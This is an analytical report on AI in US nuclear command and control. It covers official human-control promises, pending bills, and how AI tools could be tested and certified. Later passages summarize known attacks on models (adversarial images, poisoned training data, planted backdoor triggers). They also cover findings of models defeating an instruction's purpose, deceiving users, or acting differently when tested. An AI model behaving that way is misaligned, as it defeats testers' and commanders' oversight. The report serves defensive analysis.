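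Missile defense still matters to nuclear command because Golden Dome will share sensors with the warning system. Michael later said the military needed AI for Golden Dome and described having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek. Software that fires interceptors should act on much weaker evidence than a president deciding on a nuclear response. Let *B* be the harm that firing an interceptor would prevent if the missile is real, and *C* the loss from firing at nothing. Firing makes sense when the probability that the missile is real is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 999 times *C*, that threshold is 0.1 percent. For a nuclear response, acting on a false alarm would do so much harm that the threshold has to be close to certainty.

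A program tuned for missile defense might therefore label something a "missile" when it probably is not one. Warning officers who receive only the label could take it much too seriously, so they would also need the estimated probability and the sensor data behind it.

Shanahan proposes requiring analysts to disclose any use of language models in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and leaders would learn when several reports might share a source. It would probably miss many indirect cases, because an analyst may not know that an older report began as a model's summary. Shanahan also wants the military to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. Nobody could trace every connection, but even a partial map could show which few intelligence products nuclear commanders rely on most.

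### Where to start

Hays sorts possible uses by the harm they could do. The low-risk group includes maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators. Medium-risk uses include automatic message routing, help with targeting and software that decides which information leaders see first. The high-risk group includes launching without human authorization and giving advice in a fast-moving crisis if people treat that advice as authoritative. The same planning tool could therefore be low-risk in a training exercise and high-risk during an attack.

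The debaters were closer to this view than their opening speeches suggested. Mineiro admitted exaggerating a little for the debate, and ended by favoring AI mainly for the early work of planning, characterizing and identifying. Scharre ended by supporting it for tasks with plenty of data and a clear right answer. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits a 2024 article in which the two argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. Shanahan also accepts AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research.

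Maintenance and intrusion alerts are therefore good places to begin, followed by software that helps sort sensor data while keeping the original data available to people. Tools that draft nuclear options during a crisis should come last, if at all. This order differs from STRATCOM's, since decision support was the only use that Cotton described in 2024 as already in development. The command may have started with low-risk planning work, but its public statements are too general to confirm this.

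The choice of where to use AI will also need regular review. Hays thinks the equipment now being installed may still be in service when AI far exceeds human abilities, and says the present system is "wholly unprepared" for that. Designers cannot know what such AI would be good for, but they can keep AI tools separate enough from the basic warning and communications equipment that operators can replace or switch off the tools without interrupting warning or communications.

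## Keeping the nuclear decision with humans: what officials and Congress have promised

Since 2022, officials under two presidents have promised that AI will not take over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many people prepare the information a president would use to make that decision, and others turn the decision into an order and carry it out. The promises differ in which of these steps they cover and in their legal force. As of early December 2026, none appears to be a binding prohibition.

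### Six versions of the promise

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep humans involved "in all cases" in decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to Slashdot's *Nuke-Launching AI Would Be Illegal Under Proposed US Law*. General Cotton gave a shorter version of this promise in October 2024 while promoting AI as a way to make better decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). That December, Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

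In his written posture statement to Congress in March 2025, Cotton returned to the 2022 wording. Admiral Correll used new wording in his statement a year later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft law in the last row of the table, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026.

| Date | Source | Key words | Steps covered |
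|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Before and after the decision |
| October 2024 | Cotton, speech | "a human decision" in the loop | The decision |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | After the decision |
| March 2025 | Cotton, posture statement | The same key words as in 2022 | Before and after the decision |
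| March 2026 | Correll, posture statement | AI "will not replace the human decision-making critical to advising and executing" | Advice before the decision, execution after it |
| June 2026 | Senate committee draft | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision |

Engineers usually call a person "in the loop" if a system cannot proceed until that person acts, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless the person steps in. The 2022 sentence does not define "in the loop", so it is unclear whether the person has to check the machine's work or only approve the result.

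Section 1638 first gives a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI could make early warning networks and strategic communications more secure and planning more efficient, provided that it does not make critical systems easier to compromise. The section then declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This policy statement does not cover the information that reaches the president. Unlike the other versions, however, it covers whether the weapons work properly and whether a message comes from someone with the authority to send it.

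In November 2024, a month before section 1638 became law, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) compared that policy with section 1638.

### Did the promise change in 2026?

The 2022 and 2025 wording commits the Department of Defense to keeping a person involved in every critical action. Correll's wording commits it only to not replacing human decision-making, so the promise may not cover steps that involve no decision. Correll also wrote "advising" where the earlier texts had "informing". A radar track or an intelligence summary can inform a president, but normally only a few senior people advise one.

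Suppose a language model summarizes intelligence reports for the STRATCOM commander, who relies on the summary to advise the president, and nobody checks it before he receives it. Preparing that summary is arguably an action critical to informing the president, so under the 2022 wording a person should have taken part in it.

The promise to keep a human involved in "all actions" would exclude almost nothing if a commander reading the unchecked summary were enough to satisfy it. A human eventually reads the result of every such process, even if only the president does.

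Correll's wording seems to allow the unchecked summary, because the commander still gives the advice. A stricter reader could read it as ruling the summary out, on the grounds that the analyst who used to write such summaries also made decisions, mainly about what to leave out, and that the advice depended on those decisions.

There is a good case that the policy has not changed. Commanders and their staffs rewrite the posture statement every year, and this was Correll's first. The drafters could easily have used "informing" and "advising" to mean the same thing. The older wording had already stayed in place when President Trump succeeded President Biden, and the department does not appear to have announced a new policy since then. By August 2026, Correll had also said in a speech that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, GovCIO Media reported.

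The new wording may be stronger in one respect. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is technically in the loop, but the software has arguably replaced that officer's decision-making.

The new wording is therefore weak evidence that the policy has changed. It still matters, because the most recent public promise is easier to satisfy and the department is under pressure to adopt AI quickly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on AI provisions in defense bills, quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The memo was about military AI in general, so it does not show that anyone has loosened the nuclear rule. A senator could find out by asking Correll whether the 2022 sentence is still policy,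 which he could probably answer without revealing anything classified.

### How binding is each promise?

Officials or their successors can abandon a promise made in a speech. Laws are harder to change, but some don't require anything.

| Form | Example | Who can change it | What happens if officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Cotton, October 2024 | The commander or a successor | Criticism |
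| Written testimony | Correll, March 2026 | The commander, in later testimony | Congress can demand an explanation |
| Policy document | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | The president or the secretary of defense | Superiors can step in |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The department's leaders, or the president by order | Superiors can discipline those responsible |
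| Statement of policy in law | Section 1638 | Congress, by passing another law | The section sets no penalty and cuts off no money |
| Binding prohibition | The Senate draft, if it becomes law | Congress, by passing another law | Officials would be breaking the law |

It is now unclear whether the 2022 review still applies. The Trump administration decided not to conduct a full nuclear posture review with other agencies, and the Pentagon is instead reviewing nuclear strategy internally, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. No public document has replaced the 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop, but the Pentagon could drop it in the internal review without telling the public.

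The law requires a report on the country's nuclear employment strategy after a posture review, 60 days before any changes take effect. As a partial remedy, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed requiring the same report after a "similar" evaluation. The report might reveal new plans for using nuclear weapons, but it would not necessarily mention AI.

Section 1638 is more durable because a president cannot repeal it alone. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the section the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and says it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". That description goes too far, because the section states what AI "should not" do and assigns nobody to check compliance. Congress could cite the section if an administration automated too much, but it would probably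 have to pass another law or withhold money to stop the work.

Directive 3000.09 has more effect on daily work, because it sets rules for people who develop and use autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it covers weapons, so it would probably not apply to a program that summarizes intelligence or drafts a plan. The deputy secretary of defense can waive its review process for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 authorization act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of granting such a waiver.

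A president can also have the directive rewritten quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That phrase could reinforce the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, but it does not specify which steps a person must perform.

The AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress told the department to create in the fiscal 2026 act, could also write a clearer rule. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress a strategy for advanced AI that includes guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs both this committee and the council that oversees nuclear command, so that officer could bring a rule from one to the other. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and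 Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the department had set it up.

### Bills that would make the promise a prohibition

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an automated system that lacked "meaningful human control". The funding ban applied to launching weapons and not to informing the president, so the bill would have turned only part of the 2022 policy into law, although Common Dreams described it as a way to codify that policy. The bill did not pass.

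Democratic senators tried again in 2026, as part of broader limits on military AI. Elissa Slotkin argued in a summary of her proposal, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), that the launch decision should rest "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarizes what appears to be the same bill, S. 4113. According to that summary, the bill would bar the department from using AI to "execute" a launch or detonation, which is different from deciding on one.

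A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would stop AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of the bill's text into the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. The committee did not adopt a broader proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI in nuclear targeting as well.

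The prohibition could still be removed before the bill becomes law. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Slotkin and Gillibrand voted against it. In July the House passed its own version 216 to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In that version, the House asks the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and to identify the people responsible for using force.

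The Senate has had more trouble with its bill. A vote to take it up failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats were objecting to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In November they were also trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). Neither dispute concerns nuclear AI, and the ban has support from both parties on the committee. But Congress does not appear to have agreed on a final text by early December, and negotiators could still drop or reword the ban.

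If it passes, the Senate ban would forbid something that no American official has publicly proposed. Its main value would be to stop a future administration from quietly changing its mind. A wider ban would affect more of what STRATCOM wants to do but would be harder to write. US law defines AI so broadly that a ban on AI in targeting could outlaw even fixed-rule programs that calculate a missile's range.

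### AI that ranks warning data

If software ranked 5,000 sensor and intelligence reports by importance during a crisis, and warning officers had time to read only the top 50, they would miss a report ranked 51st even if it exposed a false alarm. People would still make the assessment, but the software's ranking would determine which reports they based it on.

The 2022 wording would require a human in the loop if the software's ranking of reports is "critical" to informing the president. The ranking seems likely to be critical when nobody has time to read the lower-ranked reports, and less likely to be when the software only reorders a short list. The wording does not specify who decides what is critical. One way to comply would be to have an officer check a sample of the low-ranked reports, with the power to override the ranking.

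Correll's wording would probably allow the software without such a check, as long as officers still judged whether an attack was under way. Section 1638 would allow it too, since Congress listed early warning among the promising uses of AI. The Senate ban would not apply, because ranking reports is not a decision to launch.

### AI that drafts strike options

Suppose the president asks for a limited response. A program produces 30 possible strikes and recommends three, which an officer presents to the president.

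Correll's wording is strongest here, because choosing what to recommend is central to advising. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, he listed what would probably go into a recommendation on using strategic forces: the president's objectives, the position of the forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. AI would have replaced the human decision-making that Correll promised to keep if the program weighed all of this and the officer only read out the results, but not if planners set the criteria, examined the rejected options and changed the drafts. The department would have to test whether planners could do this in a few minutes.

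The 2022 wording has much the same result, since the options inform the president's decision. The laws add little. In section 1638, Congress favored using AI to make planning more efficient, and the section's rule about human action applies only to carrying out a decision the president has already made. The Senate ban would not affect the program because the president still chooses. Gillibrand's proposal is the only 2026 bill discussed here that is clearly aimed at this kind of work.

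### AI that sends an authenticated order

In the last case, after the president chooses an option and officers confirm the president's identity, software writes, encrypts and transmits the emergency action message with no further human action at the command center.

Section 1638 is most useful here because it calls for human action in executing the president's decision and protects the process of checking that a message is genuine. Machines already encrypt and relay messages, so the section cannot sensibly require people to do everything by hand. A reasonable minimum would be for a person to compare the finished message with the president's choice before releasing it. The 2022 wording supports the same rule, because sending the order is plainly an action critical to executing the decision.

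Correll's wording is less clear than the 2022 wording about whether sending an authentic order counts as decision-making. It is better seen as such, because an officer who compares the message with the order is deciding whether the message is correct, and an error at that point could send the wrong attack plan to every missile crew. But officers cannot overrule the president, so under Correll's wording, though not the 2022 wording, one could argue that this step involves no decision-making for AI to replace.

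The verb each bill uses also affects whether a launch order could be transmitted automatically. The Senate ban would probably permit it, because the president would already have decided to launch. A ban on using AI to "execute" a launch would be more likely to forbid it, although a lawyer could argue that the missile crews execute the launch and the software only delivers the message. Under present procedures, those crews would still have to validate the order and act together, so people would remain in the chain even if the command center were automated.

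Software could also fail by rejecting a genuine order or holding back an order to stop. Section 1638 covers the first failure fairly well by protecting message validation. The 2022 wording covers both because it applies to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The Senate ban applies only to starting a launch or detonation, so software that blocked a president's order to stop a nuclear war would not violate it.

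## Testing an AI tool before it is trusted

An officer deciding whether to override an AI tool needs to know how often and in what situations it is wrong. The military services already measure how reliably crews and radios carry out a nuclear order. Their methods suit equipment that behaves the same way every time, but many AI tools do not.

### How the services test nuclear command now

The Air Force must certify equipment before using it for nuclear work. Engineers check the design against safety rules, and commanders separately certify the crews. For the most critical software, a team independent of the developer examines the code for errors or tampering that could contribute to an unauthorized launch. Changing the software can require another review. This process relies on people being able to read the code and work out what it will do.

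Testing continues after the equipment enters service. STRATCOM set the requirements for this testing in a June 2020 instruction, SI 526-01. The Nautilus Institute obtained it through a freedom of information request, and the institute's director, Peter Hayes, published an analysis in March 2026. Under the instruction, the military services must measure the reliability of their command procedures from the transmission of an order to the release of a weapon. The crew has to receive, decode and authenticate the message within a time limit and open the weapon's coded lock if it has one.

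When feasible, a flight test begins with a practice message, so testers can follow the whole sequence. Otherwise, the services may test each phase separately. Twice a year, Minuteman crews simulate a launch by turning the keys, but the missile does not fire. Exercises called Giant Ball check the radio link between the airborne launch crews and the silos. STRATCOM grades this link green if connectivity over the previous 12 months reached 99 percent and red if it fell below 96 percent.

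Hayes objects that STRATCOM leaves the reliability of command procedures out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. In his example, a missile has a 90 percent chance of working and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, so the chance that both happen is 76.5 percent. Separate figures help engineers tell whether the missile or the procedure is at fault, but a planner who saw only the 90 percent figure would overestimate the weapon's chance of reaching its target.

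Wartime performance is even harder to estimate. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter argued that no single probability could usefully describe whether messages would get through during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover as explosions disturbed the atmosphere, aircraft moved and generators ran out of fuel. Peacetime exercises can still reveal faults. Hayes also argues that the figures could make a president readier to use nuclear weapons, but this is speculative because he does not show that any president has relied on them.

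The 2020 instruction has no measures specific to AI. Hayes would add rates of false alarms and missed detections, resistance to deliberately deceptive data, and the time people need to work with the tool. STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since then. It withheld many of the numbers from the public version, including the number of tests required, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the current testing system is.

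### Why AI is harder to certify

Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). A fixed-rule program fits that description. If it labels a cloud as a missile, an engineer can find the faulty rule, change it and test the program on the same image again.

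A trained model has no single rule that engineers can find and correct when it makes a mistake. If it mistakes clouds for missiles, they can retrain it with more pictures of clouds, but they then have to check that it still recognizes missiles. A model may also pass a test for the wrong reason. If every training photograph of a missile launcher showed snow on the ground, the model might learn to detect snow instead. It would score well on similar photographs but miss launchers photographed in summer.

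Developers also lack examples of a real nuclear attack, the event that matters most. Mishra and Reiner note that military training data are scarce compared with commercial data, and that narrow AI tools often need retraining when their surroundings change. The modernization program will change those surroundings. NORAD's Pathfinder software, for example, can combine data from more than 300 sensors. If the Space Force replaces a warning satellite with one that has a better sensor, a model trained on the old images may still perform worse on the new ones.

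The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes several ways an attacker could make an AI model fail. The attacker might alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the model to misread it. They might also corrupt the training data, or plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior long after it has passed its tests. The report came out of a workshop with 30 participants, funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

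Test results for an AI tool may not hold after an update, because the new version may do worse on some tasks even if it does better on average. A command post that installs every update runs software that has had little testing, but refusing updates leaves known faults in place.

The people using the tool also change. At first they may check every answer, but after months of correct ones they tend to check less, and they may lose the skill to do the work themselves. The way a tool presents its output can also matter a lot. In an example from the federation's report, a green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys far less urgency than a flashing red one announcing launch preparations, although both could describe the same data. Some participants thought AI could instead offset human bias, and according to the report, people sometimes distrust a good tool too much.

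Testers cannot easily measure whether operators would notice a rare error. If a tool is wrong once in 10,000 cases, an officer might work with it for months without seeing a mistake. Testers who want results within a week have to plant errors much more often, perhaps once in 20 cases, and the officer soon learns to look for them. The test will then overstate how watchful the officer would be on an ordinary night shift.

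### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose STRATCOM wants to show that a tool fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. That standard is not extreme, because a tool that handled ten alerts a day and failed at exactly that rate would make a mistake about every 2.7 years.

If the tool fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers must see no failures in enough trials that a tool failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, solving (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 trials. The number of trials needed is approximately 3/*p*.

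| Failure rate that testers want to rule out | Independent trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 4 in 100 (the threshold for a red grade on the airborne launch link) | 74 |
| 1 in 100 (the threshold for a green grade) | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. A computer might process that many recorded images in a few hours. But if each trial needs a crew for an hour, even 30,000 trials would take nearly three and a half years of testing around the clock.

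The last row is the department's limit on the chance that a warhead will detonate prematurely in normal conditions over its lifetime. Designers rely heavily on analyzing how the warhead's parts, such as weaklinks, behave under stress, rather than running three billion tests. Engineers understand large AI models far less well, so they depend much more on counting successful tests.

Simulations can supply enough trials, but the trials may not be independent. If engineers write 300 attack scenarios and make 100 versions of each by changing the weather or the time of day, they have 30,000 simulated attacks. But if those changes never affect whether the tool succeeds, they have effectively run only 300 trials, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not a lower one. If the changes matter somewhat, the test is equivalent to somewhere between 300 and 30,000 independent trials.

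The scenarios may also share the same flaw. If the simulator's developers wrongly assume that an enemy would launch all its missiles within a few minutes, every scenario will contain that error, and a tool could score perfectly by learning the simulator's patterns. The federation's report describes a related danger, that a language model could be trained on nuclear crisis scenarios it wrote itself because there are so few real ones.

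A low average failure rate does not protect against an enemy who searches for the failures. An attacker who discovers that a particular decoy fools the tool can use that decoy every time. Testing should therefore include people who try to defeat the tool, as well as a large set of ordinary cases.

### Smaller jobs and separate checks

One remedy is to give AI a narrower job that can be tested on real data, such as detecting rocket launches. Rockets put payloads into orbit roughly 300 times a year, and warning satellites can watch them. If a program detected every one for ten years, testers would have about 3,000 cases, enough to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such launches. The department would still need other evidence, or human judgment, to interpret a mass launch.

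Another remedy is to add a second tool as a check. If each tool fails in 1 case in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both fail in only 1 case in 10,000. Testers could support the claimed failure rate of each tool with about 300 trials, or about 600 in total, though their confidence that both claims hold would be somewhat lower than 95 percent.

This calculation holds only if the two tools' failures are unrelated. If the first tool fails in 1 of 100 cases and the second fails in a tenth of those, both fail in 1 of 1,000 cases, ten times the rate for unrelated failures. Confirming a very low joint rate directly would take the 30,000 trials that testers were trying to avoid, so they need some other reason to expect separate failures. They have one when a radar is paired with an infrared satellite, but not when two models are trained on the same simulated attacks.

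A person who reviews the tool's answers may be a weak second check for the same reason. If the tool is wrong in 1 of every 100 cases and a tired officer catches half of the errors, a wrong answer still gets through in 1 of every 200 cases.

The department would also have to decide what happens when the checks disagree. Suppose two tools err independently, and each misses 1 real attack in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 quiet case in 100. Requiring both to agree before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 but raise missed attacks to nearly 2 in 100. It would be safer to have any disagreement alert an officer, who could then look at the original data.

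### A proposed framework for assessing the risk

As of June 2025, participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications. A separate federation memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, suggests how the government could create some. Its author was a fellow in a six-month, part-time program for people developing policy ideas.

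Five organizations would write the framework together: STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Nuclear Security Administration. STRATCOM and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The assessment could include three kinds of test:

- measuring how often a model makes things up, under many realistic conditions and with data like those it would handle in service;
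- watching operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- attacking the tool and its operators with known methods, to find out how both respond.

The memo also recommends giving DARPA and the digital office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Defense and Energy departments' work on the nuclear arsenal, or on one of its subcommittees. In response to the possible objection that Congress has already dealt with the matter in section 1638, the memo argues that keeping a human in the loop does not solve the other problems, such as false output and attacks on the software. This is correct, because an officer can approve in good faith a recommendation based on a fabricated report.

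The tests are sensible, and the second would address a weakness that testing the software alone would miss. But the memo gives no cost or deadline. It also does not specify what score a tool needs to pass, or who could stop STRATCOM from using one that failed. Without those rules, a commander could use a tool despite a bad result.

The choice of organizations is also debatable. The Nuclear Weapons Council mainly matches warheads with the missiles and aircraft that carry them, whereas Congress gave oversight of the command system to a different council. AI specialists would probably be more useful on that council. The digital office also has a conflict of interest, because the department expects it both to speed up AI adoption and to check AI's safety. An independent test office with the power to delay a tool would be a better judge, though it would need staff with both nuclear clearances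 and AI expertise, and few people have both.

Comparing each AI proposal with alternatives is a useful step from the federation's 2025 report that the memo leaves out. If the aim is to give a president more time, for example, a change in doctrine or a simpler technical upgrade might achieve it with less risk.

### What the Defense Department's own rules cover

The Department of Defense's most detailed general rules for testing AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. The manual covers operational testing, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use, for AI in systems that the department buys, including highly secret ones. It does not appear to mention nuclear command, but nothing in its general terms exempts nuclear command.

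Several of its requirements address the problems described above. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developer never sees and that includes situations unlike the training data. They must check for "data drift," a gradual change in the information reaching the model, and test the model's resistance to corrupted data and other attacks. They must also evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Program managers must decide in advance which changes will require new tests once the tool is in service.

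The rule on independent data has a gap. The test set cannot share any examples with the training set, but both may contain synthetic data. If the same simulator produced the synthetic data in both sets, the examples would differ but still reflect the same simulator errors.

A larger gap is that the manual covers neither generative AI, which includes language models, nor reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department said it would add them when test methods matured. A program that finds launchers in satellite photographs would normally be covered, but a language model that summarizes intelligence or drafts strike options would not. It is unclear whether the department has since closed this gap.

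The department also published a guidebook in February 2025 for testing AI during development. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively. The Center for a New American Security cautioned in a March 2025 report on testing that scores on technical tests may not correlate directly with performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

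Since then, policy has put more weight on speed. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in testing and certification, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Testers would have to run 1,000 trials a day to finish 30,000 in that time, and repeat them for the next model. The strategy covers the whole department, so it does not show that STRATCOM would move this fast with a nuclear tool.

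The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, however, tells national security agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust and controllable. They must also make sure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This second requirement would help with certification, because testers would at least know when a model had changed.

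The order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They need to publish the methods only "where appropriate." The order does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that might. The Pentagon also had until early September to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but there appears to be no public report that it has.

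Congress may add its own requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would set rules for how the department reviews and verifies AI capabilities in general.

### Would a model keep to its instructions?

Even a capable model may not do what its users intend. The 2025 report by the Federation of American Scientists warns that more autonomous AI systems sometimes follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and that in some controlled tests, models have appeared capable of deceiving their users.

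These findings are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would fail at a narrow nuclear task, because the report predates the latest models. A tool that could only summarize documents on an isolated network would also have far fewer ways to cause harm than one that could act on its own. But the findings are a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone to keep a model within limits. Engineers would need to block forbidden actions outside the model, for example by giving it no connection to the software that sends orders.

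Testing would be harder still if a model could recognize a test and behave differently in real use. In that case, even 30,000 trials without an error would be weak evidence of how the model would behave in a crisis.

No public source appears to show that 2026 AI models are used in nuclear command. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), but the announcement does not mention any nuclear use.
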